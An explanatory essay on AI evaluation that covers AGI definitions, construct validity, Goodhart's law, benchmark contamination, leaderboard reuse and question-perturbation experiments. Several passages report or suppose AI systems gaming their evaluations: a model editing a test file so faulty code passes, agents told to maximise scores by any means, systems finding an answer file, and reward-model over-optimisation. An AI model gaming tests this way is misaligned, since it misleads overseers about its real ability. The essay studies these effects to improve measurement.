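# Can AI evaluations tell general intelligence from metric optimisation and self-deception about progress?

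## What a test for general intelligence has to detect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Nobody can tell how general a system's abilities are by inspecting it, so developers and outside researchers give it tasks and draw conclusions from its scores. New large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are released with tables of these scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that AGI is impossible, notes that many people take the rising scores as a sign that AGI is approaching.

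Suppose a new model takes first place on a hard mathematics test. The model may have general ability, in which case it should also do well on problems in law, biology or planning a house move. It may instead have test-specific skill, meaning anything that raises the score on one test without raising ability on other tasks, such as practice on thousands of very similar problems could produce. Or the people reading the score may want the result so much that they overlook how the model got it, for instance by having fifty attempts at each problem. These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. Evaluators cannot tell them apart from the score alone, because each predicts a high score. They need further observations for which the explanations predict different results.

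### The vocabulary of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model receives real problem reports from public software projects and tries to repair the code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed.

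The share of problems a model repairs is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for its skill as a software engineer. Engineers also have to find out what a customer needs and write code that colleagues can maintain, and a model could improve its repair rate without getting better at either.

The score also depends on the software around the model, called the harness, which determines what memory, tools and instructions the model has during the test. If the harness for a history quiz includes web search, the quiz measures how well the model looks things up, not what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with what its harness adds to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They still recommend testing the whole system, partly because people will use it in that form and partly because developers often don't disclose enough to separate the model from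 its harness. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

A held-out test is one whose items the testers keep away from developers and out of training data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they could not have seen in advance. The aim is to prevent contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. But a developer who knows what kind of question to expect can still generate many practice questions without having seen a real one.

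Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Mathematical reasoning, unlike height, can't be measured directly. It is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that researchers infer from indicators, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds content validity, the degree to which the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, so a reasoning test made up only of algebra would have low content validity.

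How much validity a test needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems do little to measure. "This system is AGI" is one of the most ambitious claims in the field, and the procedures for supporting such claims are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

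### Four definitions and the evidence each one calls for

Construct validity presupposes a construct, and researchers disagree about what general intelligence is. Four definitions cover most of the ground.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled a large collection of earlier definitions into one phrase: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into mathematics. An agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other challenge that a computer could simulate. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

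Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, with a ceiling of 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent needs success in a great many of them to score well. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its V is very high for chess and low almost everywhere else, and chess is complex enough to carry little weight. A crude program that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off would get a higher total, because it can pick up simple regularities in many different environments.

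Under this definition, evidence of general intelligence would be success across many environments that have little in common. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because no procedure computes K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure also doesn't specify a score for "human level", so it can rank systems but not determine whether one of them is AGI.

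In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, without necessarily making it any better at unfamiliar tasks. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and supports the definition with a formal argument from algorithmic information theory. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things. Good chess is therefore evidence of general intelligence in a person, but not in a machine that acquired the skill another way. Under Chollet's definition, evidence of a system's intelligence has to include what its developers built in, how much experience it had, and how far the test tasks differed from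 that experience.

For Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, the standard is a well-educated adult, and an AGI matches or exceeds that person's cognitive versatility and proficiency. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on ability tests. It gives ten domains:

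- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain contributes 10 percent of the total, and 100 percent signifies AGI. The evidence comes from many narrow tests, such as recalling the gist of a story or working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. The tests are deliberately narrow because a system may use a strong ability to cover for a weak one on a broad task, and separate tests expose the weakness. This approach has a long history of use on people, but Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that tests psychologists have validated on people may not measure the same property in machines.

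OpenAI's 2018 charter, reported that year in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, sets AGI as the company's goal and defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". After OpenAI's president suggested that people may one day date AGI's arrival to the 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found two conditions in this definition: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing each step. Evidence would come from comparing the system with the people who now do these jobs, either in the jobs themselves or in realistic imitations of them.

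The charter leaves open which occupations count and how good the work has to be. It is particularly hard to decide whether physical work should count. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, people once expected an AGI to make coffee and fix cars, then narrowed the idea to computer tasks, and more recently to economically valuable computer tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills. They also say their definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", so a result under it does not directly forecast automation.

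### One system, different verdicts

The developers of a hypothetical system have trained it on decades of records from every large occupation. It drafts contracts, keeps accounts, diagnoses patients and directs machines on building sites. It works for days without supervision and does these jobs better than most people in them. Its one odd limitation is that it retains nothing from one day to the next. When a tax rule changes, the developers retrain it overnight on a million synthetic examples.

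Under OpenAI's definition this system is AGI, since it outperforms people at most economically valuable work and needs no one to direct it. It falls short under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it scores zero on long-term memory storage and so can reach at most 90 percent even if it is perfect at everything else. Chollet's definition also counts against it, because it needs a million examples to learn a new tax rule that a junior accountant can learn from a page of guidance. Legg and Hutter's measure would give it a score without classifying it as AGI or not.

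Conversely, a system that starts with almost no knowledge but learns any new game or trade within a week would do very well by Chollet's standard, even though it would at first fail a general knowledge test and be of no use to an employer.

Suppose someone changes the harness to give the forgetful system a file where it can write notes in the evening and read them the next morning. It may then pass some of the memory tests. Whether it now has a memory depends on whether the testers count the file as part of the system, and the four definitions do not settle that. Aguilera Briones argues that competing definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself reconcile the definitions.

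### False alarm and missed arrival

Once someone has chosen a definition of general intelligence, an evaluation can go wrong in two ways. It can indicate general intelligence that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to show it when it is there (a missed arrival).

Test-specific skill is an obvious cause of false alarms. Missed arrivals get less attention, but researchers who study animals know the problem well. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who relies on sight may conclude that the rat cannot learn them at all. Scoring rules can have the same effect. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the customer than the one the scoring rule expected. (The airline might have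 sided with the scoring rule.)

Making false alarms less likely often makes missed arrivals more likely, and vice versa. For example, a test might allow three attempts at each task, and a system might have a 75 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, independent of the others. Under a lenient rule, the system gets credit for a task if at least one attempt succeeds. The chance of this, called pass@k for k attempts, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. Under a strict rule, all three attempts must succeed. The chance of that, called pass^k, is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. If the pass mark is 90 percent, the same system passes under the lenient rule and fails under the strict one. The lenient rule makes false alarms more likely, because one success in three attempts doesn't show dependable ability. The strict rule makes missed arrivals more likely, because competent people also slip occasionally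 and many of them might fail it too.

The choice of human comparison works in the same way. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scale from Google DeepMind on which a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a stricter definition from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, under which AGI has to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. A system that met this standard would be very unlikely to be a false alarm, but a system as capable as an ordinary, competent person would fail it, as would every person. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that the phrase "human-level" does not fix the standard either, because people differ in education,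 culture and access to tools.

Reducing one of the two errors does not always increase the other. A test with more varied tasks, or with a human comparison group under identical conditions, gives testers more information and can reduce both. Other precautions reduce one error but may increase the other. Removing a system's tools and memory, for example, prevents a clever harness from inflating the score, but it may also disable a system that depends on them for good reasons. Which error is worse depends on how people will use the result. An employer who acts on a false alarm may give important work to a system that cannot do it. Regulators may have more to fear from a test that misses a model's abilities. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A model whose abilities the tests fail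 to show could therefore escape obligations that should apply to it.

### Self-deception

People can misread even a sound evaluation. They deceive themselves about AI progress when their beliefs depend more on their hopes or fears than on the evidence. Self-deception differs from lying because the person sincerely holds the belief, and from ordinary error because ordinary mistakes are equally likely to go in either direction. One symptom is accepting welcome scores at once and asking about contamination only when scores are unwelcome.

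Enthusiasts have obvious motives for believing that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones observes that whoever defines AGI also determines when a company can announce it, and that such an announcement affects valuations and regulation. An interest of this kind gives people a reason to stop checking early, though it doesn't make their claims false. Fear can have the same effect, since someone who dreads AGI may see it in every new table of scores.

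Sceptics can deceive themselves as well. They may have built a career on the view that a method cannot work, or dislike the idea of a machine doing what they do. Chollet notes that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in animals and in other cultures, and credit it mainly to those whose behaviour they can relate to. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a related habit, the "AI effect", in which critics responded to each new achievement by a machine, such as playing good checkers, by declaring that it was not really thinking.

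Chollet thinks the critics were right that skill at checkers does not prove a machine is intelligent, even if many had earlier supposed it would, so he does not accept that they were merely moving the goalposts. This makes self-deception hard to diagnose from outside, because a critic who drops a criterion as soon as a machine meets it may have learned that the criterion was bad or may be protecting a belief. It helps to know whether the critic said beforehand which result would be convincing, and whether the enthusiast said which would be disappointing.

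## Theory: why an optimised score stops tracking ability

Researchers can learn a lot about ability from scores on a new benchmark, but much less a few years later, after developers have worked to raise them. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern that has held in the past "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

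Neither version explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus some error, selecting the highest proxy values also tends to select large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, if a company tries forty models on a short coding test and keeps the top scorer, that model will probably be good but also lucky with the questions, so its score on a second test will probably be lower.

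Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy rises above the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. An answer key with mistakes can have a similar effect on an AI test. If 5 percent of the key is wrong, a model that climbs from 60 to 80 percent has very likely improved at the subject. A model that climbs from 95 to 99 percent must have reproduced some of the mistakes, so it has probably seen the key.

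In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy by changing something that affects the proxy but not the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to grade answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. A chatbot trained to raise that score would then write longer answers that are no better.

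Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the (possibly invented) story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred them. In AI testing, the second party may be a developer who enters many private variants of a model and publishes only the best score, or the model itself, if it edits the test file so that its faulty code passes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its 2022 experiments too weak for such strategies and warned that its results might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

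*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. The first objection has some force. Goodhart was describing a relationship that collapses, whereas in the regressional case noise only makes top scorers look better than they are. The remedies also differ, because a fresh set of questions corrects for luck but not for a chatbot's learned habit of writing long answers.

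### Ability plus test-specific skill

A small model puts numbers on the regressional case. Suppose that

score = general ability + test-specific skill

where both parts count from the average of all systems. The parts are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. The best estimate of a system's ability, given its score, is then

expected ability = score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(test-specific skill))

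A system that scores 2 points above average has an expected ability of 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = +1, so we expect half of its lead to be general ability. Suppose developers then start practising for the test, some far more than others, and the variance of test-specific skill rises from 1 to 3. The same score of +2 now gives an expected ability of only 2 × 1/(1 + 3) = +0.5. The estimate is also less certain, and the chance that the system is above average in general ability falls from about 92 percent to about 72 percent.

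Rankings become less informative here because practice raises some developers' scores more than others'. If it added the same amount to every score, the ranking would be as informative as before, although comparisons with people who had not practised would still be misleading. The assumption that ability and practice are independent matters less than one might expect. Developers with the most able systems may also practise most, in which case the multiplier becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of ability, b is the variance of the amount added by practice, and c is their covariance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds the same multiplier for the highest scorers. With variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of 0.5, the expected ability in the example is +0.6 instead of +0.5.

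*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional case as the easiest to correct, since evaluators can use Bayes' rule to discount the score, as the formula above does. But this requires knowing how much test-specific skill varies, which outsiders rarely know.

A longer test would not separate the two parts of the score either. The two-part score resembles the one in classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model in which a person's observed score is a true score plus random error. Random errors average out over many questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that many errors of AI systems are not random, because the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text shift performance systematically. Test makers usually write each question in only one way, so a shift due to phrasing becomes part of the score.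 Test-specific skill also becomes part of the score, so another thousand questions of the same kind would only measure the sum of the two parts more precisely.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a machine almost any level of skill at a known task, which is a reason to expect test-specific skill to vary widely among machines. He notes that winning models on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, are often too specialised to use on the real version of the problem.

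Chollet's formal definition of intelligence has four main ingredients: the scope of the tasks, the system's prior knowledge, its experience, and the generalisation difficulty, which rises as the test situations differ more from those the system has prepared for. Roughly, a system earns more credit for skill when the generalisation difficulty is high, and less when it needed a lot of prior knowledge or experience. For example, two programs might each win 60 percent of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after two million. If they began with the same knowledge, the first has shown far more intelligence in Chollet's sense. On this view, a single skill demonstrates intelligence only if it is the ability to learn new skills across a broad range of tasks, which is the idea behind Chollet's ARC puzzles.

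Legg and Hutter raised a similar point in 2007 by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. An adult who solves a hard problem at once may be relying on experience, while someone who solves it after a very long time may have tried every possibility. They concluded that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one form of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. An experienced judge who is slow to pick up new subjects may still reason very well about difficult cases. It is also unclear, when a language model has trained on a large part of the web, how many of those documents should count as practice for a given question. Test designers can avoid having to count them by inventing tasks unlike anything in the training data, but then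 they have to show that the tasks are new.

### Why no finite test computes universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure addresses skill gained through task-specific preparation by summing an agent's expected reward, V, over every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones.

One of their illustrations, the Two Coins Game, shows how testing in varied environments can reveal differences between agents. In each round, the player wins by correctly guessing how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" does as well as possible, and an agent that learns from the results does about equally well. With coins that each land heads 90 percent of the time, two heads come up in 81 percent of rounds and exactly one head in 18 percent. The learning agent soon wins about 81 percent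 of the time, while the fixed agent wins 18 percent. More rounds with the fair coins would not have revealed this difference.

But no test can compute the full sum, because it has infinitely many terms and each V counts reward over an unlimited future, of which a test can observe only the beginning. The weights are also hard to compute because they depend on K, the length of an environment's shortest description. A tester who has described an environment in a 200-bit program knows that its K is at most 200, but has to rule out every shorter program to find the exact value. Some of those programs may run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether they will ever finish.

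Program length also depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs the programs. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of this machine as highly non-trivial. A different machine changes the weights and can change which of two agents scores higher.

Testers could instead estimate the sum from a sample of environments, but the result would probably not be what they want. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those with a K of 100 or less. A faithful sample would consist largely of simple patterns, with very little that resembles law or biology. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, regards formal accounts of intelligence as idealisations that researchers can study,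 rather than as foundations for the field. That seems right for this account, which explains why tests should cover unrelated tasks but not which tasks to choose.

### The lookup table

Even perfect behaviour in every test would not convince everyone that a system is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He imagined a machine whose designers have listed every conversation that could take place within a certain time, with a sensible reply at each point. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Yet the machine works nothing out, and any intelligence in its replies is that of the people who wrote the list.

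A lookup table's score depends on which formal definition of intelligence is used. Legg and Hutter allow an agent to be any rule that turns past events into a next action, whatever happens inside it. A table that matches an intelligent agent's every action therefore gets the same score as that agent. Under Chollet's definition, the table consists entirely of prior knowledge, for which the machine gets no credit.

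In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that the behaviour of current AI systems can reveal only so much about their intelligence, and that researchers should uncover the mechanisms behind that behaviour instead of chasing high scores. For example, a model that correctly adds any two numbers below 1,000 might have memorised the answers, since there are only a million such pairs, or it might have learned a procedure for carrying digits from one column to the next. If researchers found that procedure inside the model, they would have good reason to expect correct sums for longer numbers.

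A well-known reply to Block's argument is that nobody could build the table. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) takes up the argument on the side of behavioural tests. If a conversation is 100 words long and allows only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10^100 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A machine that answers well across such a range has to work out its answers from something far more compact than a list. This arithmetic does not refute Block's point about what is possible in principle, but evaluators only test machines that exist.

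The reply works only if the test's questions come from a vast space. A table with 500 rows can answer every question in a published 500-question benchmark. A benchmark built from a few dozen question templates with changing numbers requires a little more, perhaps a stored method for each template. Evaluators who want to rely on behaviour therefore need new questions from a wide range.

How much the mechanism matters also depends on the claim. Nguyen observes that behaviourists attribute understanding to a system based on its competence, while functionalists also require its internal states to be organised in the right way. An employer using OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, does not have to settle that dispute. Knowing the mechanism helps the employer mainly to predict how the system will do on untested jobs.

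### How much damage optimisation does

*Why machines will still not rule the world* argues from Goodhart's law that rising scores are not evidence of general ability, because a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with ability, and optimisation breaks the correlation. But Goodhart's law does not quantify the effect. In the example with two normally distributed parts, heavy and uneven practice halved the expected ability behind a high score, though systems with higher scores still had more ability on average.

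El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how far an optimised score stops tracking its goal depends on how often very large errors occur (the tails of the error distribution). They assume that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call such a case "benign" if the average goal among top scorers also keeps rising. The outcome is much worse if the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors far more common. Stricter selection by score then improves the goal at first, but beyond some point makes it worse, until the top scorers are no better than the average candidate. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, even a score that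 correlates with the goal at 0.99 can mislead someone who selects fewer than the top 14 percent.

In a hypothetical test of a thousand AI systems, practice moves most scores by a few points, but ten systems of ordinary ability find the file with the answers and score 100 percent. Someone who looks only at the top ten learns nothing about ability, but most of the top 200 are able systems.

The weight of the tails does not determine the outcome on its own. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Stricter selection drove the goal towards its minimum, and did so faster when the errors had lighter tails, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. The theorems also describe what happens as scores grow without limit, whereas most benchmark scores stop at 100 percent. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of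 how common heavy tails are in real applications. Until someone measures them for AI benchmarks, the theory identifies rare, large errors as a particular danger but cannot determine how much worse a given score has become as a measure of ability.

### What years of reuse did to older benchmarks

Image recognition offers some direct evidence. For almost a decade, researchers tuned their programs on the same two test sets of pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and many expected that the programs had adapted to those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets from the same sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

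Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the order of the programs hardly changed. Later programs tended to lose less than earlier ones. They should have lost more if adaptation to the old pictures had caused the drop, since their developers had more results to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the best program fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, and the oldest type of program in the comparison fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent. Each extra point on the old tests corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures for ImageNet, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

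A related study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting (adaptation to particular test items that does not carry over to new ones). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these findings deeply surprising, given how many teams and papers had used the same data.

Some arithmetic makes them less surprising. Suppose researchers fix N candidate models in advance and test them on n questions. With 95 percent confidence, every candidate's score lies within √(ln(40N)/(2n)) of its true accuracy on questions of that kind. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 candidates, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. A million candidates would raise it only to 3.0 points. (With 500 questions and 1,000 candidates it is about 10 points, so short tests are much easier to beat by luck.)

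In practice, researchers choose each new candidate after seeing earlier results, which can make overfitting much worse. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015) proposed that this does little harm as long as researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, because they then learn very little about individual test items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a related explanation with AI agents that do machine learning research. One agent improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, guided by its scores on a fixed set of examples. Another agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments), and a third tried to rebuild the model from the summary without access to the scores. The rebuilt model closely matched the original in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short cannot record the peculiarities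 of thousands of test items, so the gains must have come from methods that work generally.

Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the scoring examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10 percent better than the result on fresh data. Rebuilding from a short message failed at all 38 and at only 6 of the other 64.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found a similar contrast in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models to study hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. Choosing these settings by looking at test results, which textbooks forbid, did inflate scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model design and benchmark the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed as long as all the models compared got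 the same treatment. By contrast, training the image models on the test data itself gave every design a score of exactly 100 percent.

Seeing a test score repeatedly therefore seems to do much less harm than having access to the answers. Image recognition researchers normally trained their programs on pictures that were separate from the test set. Developers who train language models on text from the web find it much harder to keep test questions out of the training data.

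Two features of the ImageNet result also limit what it implies about AGI. First, the new pictures came from the same source and belonged to the same thousand categories, so the study could not show whether the programs were good at anything besides sorting such pictures. Second, although the rankings stayed stable, the absolute scores fell. The best programs lost about as much accuracy on the slightly harder pictures as the field had gained in five years. A claim that a system has reached human level depends on its absolute score, so a stable ranking does little to support that claim.

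Measuring general intelligence also requires many scores rather than one, which may weaken the protection that Blum and Hardt described. When a leaderboard reports results for several tasks, many more submissions can count as the best at something, and each of them gives developers information about the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the number of test questions needed for reliable results can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so it doubles when submissions rise from a thousand to a million. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the number of questions needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, and the same rise in submissions multiplies it by about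 32.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They submitted thousands of programs that sent each question at random to one of two language models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the programs into one. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the combined program ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49 percent of trials on average. When it also revealed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the figure was 95 percent. They leave open how often developers run into this problem when nobody is deliberately attacking the benchmark.

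## Controlled experiments: changed questions, repeated trials and equal preparation

Outsiders can rarely find out whether a language model has seen a test before. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) documents that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and nobody can measure the overlap directly without that data. Developers who look for overlap may miss some of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that searches for matching text do not catch paraphrased questions, and that test material can also arrive through datasets derived from the benchmark.

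Researchers can get around this with experiments. They keep the ability being tested the same, change something that should make no difference to a system with that ability, and check whether the score changes. A child who can work out the price of seven apples can also work out the price of seven pears. If a model can answer only the question about apples, its success depended on something other than arithmetic.

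### New names, new numbers, new wording

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2024 and use GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths word problems. One team wrote roughly a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, to match the originals in style and difficulty. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored only slightly lower. Another team, led by Iman Mirzadeh, turned GSM8K problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores generally fell, and they fell much further when the team added an irrelevant detail.

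*Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports a similar comparison for three openly available models. When the problems had new names and numbers, accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5, 1.8 for Gemma 3 and 0.7 for Llama 3.1. The new problems came from only 100 templates, so a single template can change a score by a whole point, and the two smaller drops may well be due to chance. The experiment needs more templates to settle this, as more problems from the same ones would not be enough. The templates derive from GSM8K, so the models may also have seen the problems before.

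*GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote problems more deeply, changing what they describe while preserving the intended calculation and answer, and models also scored lower on these versions than on the originals. Scores fell only slightly less for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some errors recurred identically with the randomness in the models' answers turned off, so chance does not explain them. But models also solved some problems only after the rewriting, usually because it happened to clarify an ambiguous original.

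Counting only the problems a model gets wrong after they are altered can overstate the harm, because the model may also solve altered problems whose originals it failed. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) altered 677 GSM8K problems by changing either the characters' names or the format of the numbers ("60%" became "60 percent"). It counted a "flip" whenever a model solved the original and failed the altered version. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the originals and 90 percent of the altered versions, and its errors on the two are unrelated. Then 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, of the pairs are flips, even though the model is equally accurate on both versions. Another 9 percent change from wrong to right, but a count of flips leaves them out. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore measures drift in both directions, using eight open models and 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. As Jo and Wilson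 warned, a score partly reflects how the test makers phrased the questions.

It is also hard to change a question without changing its difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that new numbers are a good check for memorised answers but also alter the mathematical problem. Counting the pencils in seven boxes of eight is easier than counting those in 67 boxes of 89. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) avoids this problem in its meaning-preserving variants by keeping the numbers and the answer the same and checking each variant for validity. Its changes include misspellings, unusual layouts and relevant but unnecessary material, each at several levels of severity. These changes may still make a question harder, since a long and badly spelled question would slow many people down too.

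A drop in score under such changes shows that a model is fragile, meaning that its success depends on features of the question unrelated to the ability being tested. It doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, let alone general intelligence, because people are fragile too. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers. Most get it wrong, but many more get it right when a rule with the same logical form is about who is old enough to drink beer. Researchers who want to use fragility as evidence that a model falls short of human generality therefore have to test people on both versions of the questions too.

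A stable score is limited evidence of general intelligence. The model probably hasn't memorised the answers, but practice on thousands of varied grade-school problems could let it pass every experiment described so far without making it any better at other subjects.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this practice "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, since the test questions stay out of the training data. Developers may add question-and-answer exercises, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a particularly direct method, in which a small program scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and developers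 keep the top-scoring 10 percent of the text.

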